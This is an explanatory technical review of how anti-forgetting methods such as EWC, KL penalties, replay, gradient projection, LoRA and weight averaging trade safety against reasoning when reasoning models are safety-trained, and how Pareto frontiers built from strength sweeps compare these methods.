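# Comparing anti-forgetting methods by their safety–reasoning trade-off frontiers

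## What is traded when a model is trained for safety, and why is one pair of scores not enough?

A large language model is trained in stages. It first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it on smaller, chosen sets of examples (post-training) so that it follows instructions, works through problems or refuses dangerous requests. Every stage changes the same numbers, the model's weights, so a later stage can damage abilities learned in an earlier one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes it as interference, in which weights that adapt to a new task disturb what the model knew about older ones. Continual learning is the field that studies how to avoid such forgetting, and an anti-forgetting method is any technique that preserves old abilities while the model learns something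 new.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often gets worse at mathematics and science. Many anti-forgetting methods are designed to limit this loss, but they are hard to rank because a developer can apply any of them weakly or strongly, which changes both the safety and reasoning scores.

### Reasoning models and safety training

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, whether or not the user asks it to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the typical early examples, and reports no obvious difference in structure between such models and ordinary chat models. The behaviour comes from training, either reinforcement learning that rewards correct results or fine-tuning on long worked solutions. This training tends to weaken the refusals the chat model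 had learned, so developers add a round of safety training afterwards.

The simplest kind of safety training is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful questions paired with refusals to make those refusals more probable. Safety preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a safe answer marked as better and a harmful one marked as worse. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It measures this ranking relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training, and a number called beta controls how far the model may drift from that copy. DPO doesn't need the separate reward model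 that earlier methods trained, or the reinforcement learning they then ran against it.

If the training data contain only harmful questions and refusals, they don't reward the model for retaining other abilities, such as algebra. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) therefore treats the loss of general ability during safety training as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

The trade-off has two axes, reasoning and safety. Reasoning accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right. Researchers measure safety in several ways that sound alike. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, while the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that draw a harmful answer. These two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model may ramble without refusing or giving a harmful answer.

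The safety score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched the thinking mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. With thinking on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest of the four models and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the latter change was not statistically significant. They also judged the written reasoning separately, since a model can give harmful details there and then refuse in its final answer.

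### The Safety Tax experiment

The loss got its name from a fairly small experiment in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They then gave it supervised safety training on 1,000 examples for five epochs (passes over the data), updating all its weights.

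They did this with two datasets. They assembled the first, DirectRefusal, themselves. It pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!"), followed by a refusal. The second was a sample of the dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues published in *SafeChain* (2025), in which the thoughts are long and vary with the question.

Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with three tests: AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used an automatic classifier to count the harmful answers. Their "harmful score" is the attack success rate on these undisguised requests, so lower is better.

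| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (starting model) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points. That is more than the 22.64 points reasoning training had added, so the model ended up worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but it left the harmful score at nearly twice the chat model's.

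Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more reasoning models built on the same chat model, using GPQA as the only reasoning test. Each cell gives GPQA accuracy, then harmful score.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | + DirectRefusal | + SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 / 60.4 | 35.35 / 0.8 | 51.52 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 / 50.7 | 40.40 / 6.3 | 54.55 / 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 / 29.5 | 34.85 / 1.2 | 41.41 / 30.5 |

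Accuracy fell in all six cases, but the size of the fall is less settled. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), who share a member with the first group, also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and report the same learning rate and number of epochs. After training, their model scored 35.4 on GPQA, almost the same as the earlier one, but it lost 18 points on MATH500 where the earlier one had lost 43. All of these runs used supervised examples. Huang and colleagues did not try preference pairs, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning would do the same damage.

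Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, have since put the tax into a formula. With J(θ₀) for the reasoning performance of the starting model and J(θ) for its performance after safety training, the safety tax is

T = max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0).

DirectRefusal's tax on s1.1-32B is therefore 63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points, and a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the score after training from the score before, so an improvement gives a negative tax. It also measures general ability and uses the broader term "alignment tax". Wang and colleagues likewise count losses in coding and conversation. None of these definitions includes a term for safety, although whether a seven-point loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much safety the developer gained.

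### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

An operating point is the pair of safety and reasoning scores from one trained model at one setting. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. A method's trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of its operating points that no other point from that method dominates.

Take an invented method that someone has run at four settings, with safety as the percentage of harmful questions that draw no harmful answer.

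| Run | Safety | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 55 |
| C | 83 | 50 |
| D | 97 | 35 |

B is both safer and more accurate than C, so B dominates C and there is no reason to deploy C. A, B and D form the frontier, because moving from any one of them to another improves one score and lowers the other. Suppose a rival method has a single run, which scores 92 for safety and 45 for reasoning. That run neither dominates nor is dominated by any of the four. Whether the rival is better depends on what the first method would score between B and D, where nobody has run it.

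The Safety Tax results follow the same pattern. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal is 30 points better on harmful answers and SafeChain is 24 points better on average accuracy, so neither dominates the other. None of the four rows in the first table dominates any other, including the starting model, which had no safety training. The second table has one dominated point, LIMO32B after SafeChain training, which is less accurate than the original model and one point more harmful.

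The two points for s1.1-32B fit more than one explanation. Long, varied reasoning may be better teaching material than a fixed refusal, in which case SafeChain would keep more accuracy at every level of safety. Or both datasets may push the model along much the same curve, and DirectRefusal pushed it further. A shorter run on DirectRefusal would then have landed about where SafeChain did. It might even have reached a better trade-off.

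The second reading is plausible, because the amount of training matters a lot. Xie and colleagues trained the smaller s1.1-7B on increasing amounts of DirectRefusal, including subsets of 100, 300 and 600 examples, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the amount grew. Safety needed far less data. Ten examples lowered the harmful score from 55.1 to 5.7, and a thousand lowered it to 1.2. They report no reasoning score for the ten-example model, which may have gained most of the safety while losing much less reasoning accuracy.

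Different stopping rules and constraint strengths produce different points on the frontier between capability and alignment (*SAHOO*, 2026). Testing the model several times during training shows more of that frontier with little extra compute. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested the model after every epoch on DirectRefusal and plotted each checkpoint as a separate point. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) has six checkpoints for a supervised run and six for a DPO run, with a separate frontier for each, but its trade-off is between a value that the training targets and side effects on other values.

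### Does SafeChain preserve reasoning?

Huang and colleagues say their SafeChain result contradicts that of Jiang and colleagues, who reported that training on the dataset makes models safer and preserves their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. Jiang and colleagues trained two smaller models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on all 40,000 examples. DeepSeek had made these models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

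The scores mostly support the claim, with some variation. R1-7B fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, a drop of two questions out of thirty, and R1-8B fell from 86.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500. But R1-8B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME, and scores on the coding test LiveCodeBench barely changed. The safety gains were modest. On StrongReject, a test set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4% for R1-7B and from 46.6% to 62.3% for R1-8B.

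For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contained no long reasoning. The share of safe responses on StrongReject rose to 95.2% and 98.1%, but R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Again, neither dataset dominates, because the one that improved safety much more also greatly reduced reasoning performance, which the other left almost unchanged.

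The disagreement is smaller still for DeepSeek32B, the model in the Safety Tax experiment closest to the ones Jiang and colleagues used. Training on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by about one point and its harmful score only from 50.7 to 42.1, roughly the pattern Jiang and colleagues had found. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain does little damage to this model because a DeepSeek model wrote the examples, so they resemble what DeepSeek32B would write anyway.

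Xie and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They had s1.1-7B rephrase DirectRefusal, then trained the model on the rephrased version. Its average accuracy was 48.7% afterwards, compared with 18.5% after training on the original wording. Its average safety score was lower, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%, so the rephrased version does not dominate the original despite the large gain in accuracy.

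SafeChain seems to preserve reasoning in some models but not in others. The cause is harder to identify because the two groups also differed in model size, number of examples and safety tests. Each result, whether reasoning survived or suffered, also describes only one operating point per model and dataset.

### The same conflict in reverse

Much of the evidence on anti-forgetting methods comes from a related problem, in which a developer teaches a safe model something new and tries to preserve its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. Alssum and colleagues treat safety as the first task and a customer's data (school mathematics, sentiment classification or code) as the second, and compare methods by attack success rate. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction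 Penalty* (2026), the new skill is reasoning itself, taught to safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 10,000 worked examples.

The methods are largely the same in both directions, but the ability that needs protection differs, and this can change which method works. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing the two problems. They studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. LoRA kept reasoning nearly intact when they added safety to reasoning models, but it did not give a good trade-off when they added safety to a small chat model, where the ability they needed to protect was instruction following.

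Their explanation is that learning to refuse requires changing the weights in very few directions, while reasoning is spread over many and can tolerate some disturbance. In the reverse problem, the model is trained for reasoning and its refusals have to be protected. If they are right, a method that ranks first at protecting refusals could well rank lower at protecting reasoning.

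## How does each method's strength setting move a model between safety and reasoning?

Safety training lowers a loss, L_safe(θ), which measures how badly a model with weights θ does on the safety examples. Many anti-forgetting methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose weights are θ₀:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + λ × (distance from the starting model)

When the strength setting λ is zero, each method is ordinary safety training. When λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the safety loss and the model stays at its starting point, so it keeps its reasoning ability but becomes no safer. The methods measure distance from the starting model differently, so they produce different models at intermediate values of λ.

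Alssum and colleagues formulated several of these methods for the reverse problem, preserving safety while training on other tasks. When the model is instead trained for safety, any stored examples or gradients come from reasoning.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest distance is the sum of squared changes in the weights, known as an L2 penalty:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

This differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared the two on image networks and found the pull towards the starting weights much more effective, even in combination with early stopping. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the same penalty to a language model, OpenLLaMA-3B, while training it to score well with a model of human preferences.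 (Their printed objective adds the penalty to a reward that training maximises, which would encourage distance. It should be subtracted.)

An L2 penalty charges the same price for moving any weight, although some weights matter far more to reasoning than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own price, Fᵢ:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced EWC, derives each weight's penalty coefficient from a probabilistic argument. Training on the old task makes some weight values more plausible than others. EWC approximates the resulting probability distribution with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, and the Fisher information, Fᵢ, measures how narrow the curve is in direction i. A weight with a narrow curve can change only slightly before performance on the old task suffers.

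To estimate Fᵢ, a developer runs old-task examples through the model, takes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight, squares it and averages the squares over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples gave a stable estimate for image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, but this is weak evidence about a language model with billions of weights. Summing the squared gradients over 200 examples instead of averaging them makes each Fᵢ 200 times larger, so the developer needs a λ 200 times smaller for the same penalty.

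At λ = 0 EWC has no effect, and at very large λ it freezes every weight whose Fisher value is above zero. Weights with a Fisher value of exactly zero can still change at any λ, so even the model trained with the largest λ in a sweep may differ from the starting model.

### Penalties on the outputs

Two models can have quite different weights and give nearly the same answers, which is a reason to penalise changes in the answers instead. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as they diverge. In reinforcement learning, with a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to question x, training maximises

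E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π₀),

where π_θ and π₀ are the answer probabilities of the trained model and the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the known solution to this problem:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A very large beta makes the exponent nearly zero and leaves the starting model almost unchanged, while a very small beta puts almost all the probability on the highest-reward responses. Suppose the starting model answers a harmful question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and refusing earns one more unit of reward than answering. The ideal model then refuses 23% of the time at a beta of 1, 45% at 0.5 and 99.96% at 0.1.

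During safety training, the KL penalty usually applies to answers to the safety prompts, where the starting model's behaviour needs to change. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to the penalty for this reason in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. Training without the penalty gave strong safety but a large drop in general ability, while adding it preserved general ability but removed much of the safety gain. These results are two points on the same trade-off curve, and a smaller beta (the penalty's weight) might have given a better balance between them. It is also unclear which beta they used, since the text gives 0.1 and the list of hyperparameters gives 0.001.

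DPO builds the same beta into a loss on pairs of answers. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one, compared with the starting model. The loss for that pair is

−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For σ(βm) to reach 0.9, m must be about 4.4 when beta is 0.5 and about 22 when beta is 0.1, so a smaller beta requires a larger departure from the starting model. When beta is zero, the loss is the same constant for every model, so training has no effect. The unprotected end of a DPO sweep is therefore a small positive beta.

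Distillation penalises differences in outputs more directly. In learning without forgetting (LwF), the starting model acts as a teacher and the model in training has to match it. Alssum and colleagues match the last hidden state, the list of numbers h(x) from which the model computes its next word:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + β E‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

LwF takes its expectation over the new task's prompts, so it needs no stored data from the old task. After the swap, those prompts are the harmful questions. A very large beta holds the hidden states for those questions fixed, so safety training can do little to change the model's answers to them. Reasoning benefits only indirectly, because the same weights process both harmful questions and reasoning prompts.

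### Replay

Replay protects reasoning with examples of reasoning. The developer mixes old data into the safety training:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + λ L_old(θ)

With replay, setting λ to zero gives plain safety training. When λ is very large, the model trains mostly on the old data and the safety examples have little effect. A very large λ returns the starting model under the penalties above, but not under replay, because training on the old data keeps changing the weights. Reasoning might even improve beyond its starting level if the replayed data are good.

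Developers often set the weight by changing the amount of replayed data instead of multiplying the loss. Lin and colleagues tested weights from 0.25 to 4 this way. A weight of 4 meant four tokens (word fragments) of pretraining text for every token of alignment data. With 400 million alignment tokens, that setting replayed 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data. Some abilities may hardly have appeared in that sample, and raising λ cannot protect an ability that the replayed data do not cover.

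Whether a run counts as light or heavy replay also depends on whether the developer measures the mixing ratio in examples or tokens. One baseline in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* mixes 10,000 safety examples with 10,000 general ones, but the general examples are much longer. Training on the safety data alone processed 3.97 million input tokens, and training on the mixture processed 25.21 million, so the general data accounted for more than five times as many tokens as the safety data.

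A developer who lacks the original data can have the model generate text to replace it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that this text greatly reduces forgetting, even in instruction-tuned models, provided the model has enough capacity for both old and new material. Most experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters, with only one at the billion-parameter scale.

Dark experience replay (DER) combines replay with distillation. Its buffer B holds old prompts x together with the starting model's logits z, the raw scores it gave to each possible next token:

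L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + λ E‖f_θ(x) − z‖², over (x, z) in B

Here f_θ(x) is the current model's logits. For safety training, the buffer would hold mathematics or science problems, so DER can keep the model's behaviour on those stable while leaving it free to change on harmful questions, a separation LwF doesn't make. A DER sweep has two settings, λ and buffer size, and a large λ with a small buffer may preserve the model's behaviour on the stored problems but not on much else.

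### Gradient projection

A gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Projection methods remove from each safety step the part that would interfere with reasoning. Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) computes a second gradient, g_ref, on stored reasoning examples. If its dot product with the safety gradient g is negative, the two conflict, and A-GEM replaces g by

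g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

If the dot product is zero or positive, the step goes ahead unchanged. OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, always projects, and uses several reference gradients, one for each ability to protect. It turns them into a set of perpendicular unit directions, the columns of a matrix U, and applies

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

The update then has no component along any of the protected directions. Among all steps that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, this one lowers the safety loss fastest. "To first order" means the guarantee holds for very small steps and weakens as they add up. OGPSA recomputes the reference gradients every K steps because the directions that matter shift as the weights change.

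Neither rule has a continuous strength setting like λ, though a developer could add one by subtracting only a fraction of the protected component, from 0 to 1. OGPSA's settings are the number of protected directions (the rank), the refresh interval K and the choice of reference data. With no protected directions, OGPSA is ordinary safety training, and with as many independent directions as weights, it could not change the model at all. The experiments protect only one or two directions, far below that upper limit.

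K does not work as a strength setting. If refreshing more often simply protected more, general ability should rise and safety should fall. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after DPO training with OGPSA, where higher is better throughout:

| Refresh interval | StrongReject (safety) | SimpleQA (facts) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 |
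| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 |
| Never | 65.07 | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 |

Frequent refreshing raised the safety score by fifteen points. It also improved factual recall but lowered MMLU, while instruction following was best at an intermediate refresh frequency. The choice of reference data had a more predictable effect. Protecting a direction drawn from truthfulness examples gave 3.17 on SimpleQA, compared with 1.94 for a direction drawn from helpfulness examples. Varying the reference data therefore changes which ability the method protects, as well as how much.

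Niu and colleagues' method, NSPO, protects a layer's outputs instead of a set of loss gradients. They run 1,000 general prompts through the starting model and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix K (unrelated to OGPSA's refresh interval). The layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W₀. If training adds a change Δ for which ΔK = 0, then

(W₀ + Δ)K = W₀K,

and the layer gives exactly the same outputs on those prompts as before. To find such changes, Niu and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are the directions the inputs point in. The eigenvalues measure how much the inputs use each direction. They keep the unused directions as the columns of a matrix Û and multiply every safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ.

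Real inputs use nearly every direction a little, so the method needs a threshold, set at 0.0005 in the paper, below which a direction counts as unused. Lowering the threshold protects more directions and leaves less room for safety training, until at zero almost nothing can change. A high enough threshold protects nothing. The threshold is closer to a continuous setting than anything in OGPSA, but it makes the exact guarantee approximate, because the inputs still slightly use the directions counted as unused.

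The threshold had little effect over the range Niu and colleagues tested. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, lowered the attack success rate on the SORRY-Bench safety test from 22.95% to 21.14%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 39.1% to 38.4%, but accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 74.7% to 75.1%. The first two changes fit the trade-off between safety and ability that Niu and colleagues describe. Tracing a frontier would require a much wider range of thresholds.

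### Low-rank updates

LoRA's add-on to each frozen weight matrix W₀ is a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The product BA has rank at most r, so it can change the layer's behaviour in only r independent directions. At r = 0 the model cannot change, and at full rank LoRA can represent any update that ordinary training could make.

Rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move. A low-rank run can therefore end up far from the starting model, and a rank-one update with large entries can do more damage than a small full-rank one. The effect of a given rank also depends on which layers are updated. Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 512 on the feed-forward layers alone, and only 512 gave reasonable alignment. When they also adapted the attention layers, rank 16 was enough.

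### Averaging before and after

Weight averaging begins after training has finished. The developer takes the starting weights θ₀ and the safety-trained weights θ₁ and mixes them:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the starting model, and α = 1 gives the fully safety-trained one. Each value in between gives another operating point without further training, though each resulting model still has to be tested. Every other method needs a new training run for each setting, except that checkpoints saved during a single run also provide operating points.

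The curve depends on its far endpoint, θ₁, which changes with the learning rate and dataset. It is also not guaranteed to be smooth, because averaging two models' weights does not simply average their outputs. Lin and colleagues also developed a version with a separate α for each part of the network, which allows a larger set of models than the single curve.

MagMax, which Alssum and colleagues tested, is another way to merge models. It compares how far each weight moved from the base model in each stage of training, keeps the larger movement, and multiplies the result by a scaling factor. Researchers can also try different values of this factor without retraining.

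### Why equal settings do not mean equal protection

The settings are in different units. An L2 weight multiplies squared changes in parameters, a distillation weight multiplies squared differences in outputs, and beta in the KL penalty multiplies a difference between probabilities. Lin and colleagues' sweeps give an idea of the spread:

| Method | Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (absolute changes in weights) | λ | 0.04 to 1 |
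| L2 penalty | λ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation | λ | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.1 |
| KL penalty on the reward | β | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Replay | replayed data per unit of alignment data | 0.25 to 4 |
| Averaging | α | 0 to 1 |

A value of 0.1 falls within the range in nearly every row, but it means something different in each. For averaging, the scale is reversed, so a smaller α keeps the model closer to its starting point.

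A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can mislead a comparison. Both weights start at zero, where reasoning is perfect. The reasoning loss is ½(10a² + b²), so moving a away from zero does ten times as much damage as moving b by the same amount. The safety loss is ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²). Unprotected training minimizes the safety loss by moving both weights to 1, where the safety loss is 0 and the reasoning loss is 5.5.

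With an L2 penalty of weight λ, the best compromise is a = b = 1/(1 + λ). EWC, with Fisher values of 10 and 1, gives a = 1/(1 + 10λ) and b = 1/(1 + λ).

| Method | λ | a | b | Safety loss | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.375 |
| EWC | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.129 | 1.663 |
| EWC | 0.217 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.250 | 0.835 |
| EWC | 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.166 |

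With L2 at a weight of 1 and EWC at 0.1, L2 forgets less, with a reasoning loss of 1.375 against EWC's 1.663. But EWC also learns more safety at that setting. Raising its weight to about 0.217 gives both methods a safety loss of 0.25, and EWC's reasoning loss falls to 0.835, almost 40% below L2's. Comparing the methods at a weight of 1 would instead exaggerate EWC's advantage, because its reasoning loss is one eighth of L2's but its safety loss is more than twice as high.

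EWC does best in this example because its Fisher values equal the true curvature of the reasoning loss. Its penalty is therefore λ times that loss, so no other method could reach a lower reasoning loss at the same safety loss. In real models, the Fisher values may not match the curvature, because EWC estimates it from a sample of data, only at the starting point, and ignores interactions between weights. If the estimate swapped the two values in this example, EWC would have a reasoning loss of about 3.43 at a safety loss of 0.25, far worse than plain L2.

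The same example shows why a projection can go stale. At (0, 0) the reasoning loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. A reference gradient computed there and never refreshed would not protect reasoning at all, because all the damage comes from curvature, which shows up in the gradient only after the weights move.

The same beta can keep a model closer to its starting point under one method than under another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with IPO, which uses the same beta but replaces DPO's loss with (βm − 1)². That loss is lowest at m = 1/β, so at a beta of 0.1, IPO pushes m toward 10 and no further. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows. In the paper's experiments, IPO generally ended up closer to the starting model than DPO at the same beta. The smallest of the three models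 tested also drifted much further than the larger two under the same settings.

A more promising common scale is how far the model drifts during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised and reinforcement learning had different trade-off frontiers, but their curves of forgetting against KL coincided. Reporting KL next to λ or beta would at least show how far each run had moved. It may not rank the methods by forgetting, because EWC and gradient projection are meant to let a model drift in directions that do not hurt reasoning. When they succeed, they should cause less forgetting at the same KL.

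### Learning rate and training length

Ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, also move the operating point. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent on the safety loss moves a and b together from 0 towards 1. Both pass 0.5 at the seventh step with a learning rate of 0.1, and at the 69th with a rate of 0.01. Stopping at 0.5 gives the same model as using an L2 penalty of weight 1 or averaging the start and end points equally. The three match this closely only because the safety loss curves equally in both directions. The example still shows that early stopping is an anti-forgetting method with its own strength setting, and Lin and colleagues treat it as one.

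A low learning rate has a similar effect in real models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes it as implicit regularisation that keeps the model near its original features and abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a bound on the forgetting in a single step is proportional to

η √(loss on the current batch),

with η as the learning rate. Under a constant rate the bound is highest when the loss is high, typically early in training. The proposed method, FINCH, therefore sets η in inverse proportion to the square root of the loss, taking small steps at first and larger ones later. Simply lowering the rate throughout also reduced forgetting, but new-task accuracy then fell short. That is the familiar trade-off, reached without any anti-forgetting penalty.

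Differences in scores between methods can come from their learning rates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for its other runs. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so this isn't a mistake, but the LoRA scores reflect both the low rank and the hundredfold larger learning rate. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may also look worse than it would with better tuning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), it was highly competitive with a more elaborate self-distillation method when its hyperparameters were chosen for old abilities as well as new ones.

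### When weaker protection makes the model worse at both

It is tempting to assume that weaker protection always buys more of the new behaviour. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found otherwise. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third preference method, SLiC, at seven values of beta. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against reference ones. As beta fell and the models drifted further, the share of wins first rose and then declined, tracing a hump. The curve

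R(d) = d(p − q log d), with d = √KL,

fitted the results well, where p and q are constants estimated from the data. It peaks at d = exp(p/q − 1), and any drift beyond that lowers quality.

Training length followed the same pattern. Runs with weak KL constraints performed best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL kept growing. The largest model was less prone to this, and under IPO it declined little or not at all.

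These experiments measured summary quality, so they don't establish that refusals follow the same hump-shaped curve. If refusals do, some low-beta models in a DPO sweep would be both less safe and worse at reasoning than a model in the middle of the sweep. The run with the least protection would then be a poor estimate of the safest model a method can produce.

Lin and colleagues saw a more abrupt version of this with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the models collapsed before reaching their best reward, sometimes suddenly refusing to answer or replying in incomplete sentences. Lin and colleagues saw this across more than 20 runs and made 0.05 the lowest value in their comparison. Anyone measuring safety by refusal rate could mistake such a collapse for an improvement.

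Old abilities can also improve before they decline. During Lin and colleagues' main training runs, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily as the reward rose, but accuracy on common-sense questions improved at first and fell only later. Testing a single checkpoint would have missed either the early improvement or the later decline.

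## How is a frontier built from trained models, and how are two frontiers compared?

A developer builds a frontier from a sweep, training the same starting model many times with one method at different strength settings and scoring every resulting model on safety and reasoning. The choice of strengths, the data behind each score and the way the points are joined all affect the curve. When two curves are compared, two reasonable summaries of them can rank the two methods differently.

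### Running the sweep

A setting such as λ can matter across several powers of ten, so it makes sense to multiply it by a constant factor from one run to the next. For K values between λ_min and λ_max,

λₖ = λ_min (λ_max/λ_min)^(k/(K−1)), with k = 0, 1, …, K−1.

Nine values from 0.001 to 10, spaced by a constant factor, begin 0.001, 0.0032, 0.01 and 0.032. Nine evenly spaced values would begin 0.001 and 1.251, leaving the three powers of ten in between untested. *RL's Razor* spaced the learning rates in its image experiment by a constant factor, with 15 values from 0.000003 to 0.001. A setting that runs from 0 to 1, such as α in weight averaging, can use even steps.

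The range should run from a weak end, where the scores match those of ordinary safety training, to a strong end, where for most methods they match those of the starting model. If the scores are still changing at the last value, the frontier stops too early, and another method may look better beyond that point only because the first has no results there.

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep that covers most of these steps. They optimised a safety instruction in the prompt of Google's Gemma 3 1B without changing the model's weights. Their two axes were attack success and over-refusal (declining harmless requests), but the procedure also applies to reasoning. They tried 16 strengths from 0 to 5,000. Low values pushed attack success below 2% and over-refusal above 50%, while values of 1,000 or more brought the model back near its behaviour with the original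 instruction, so the sweep reached both ends.

They also divided their 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into three sets of 100, matched for type of harm and difficulty. They optimised the instruction on one set, picked promising checkpoints on another (the validation set), and kept the last for the final scores (the test set). In a comparison of anti-forgetting methods, the developer uses the validation set to choose the learning rate and stopping point for each strength.

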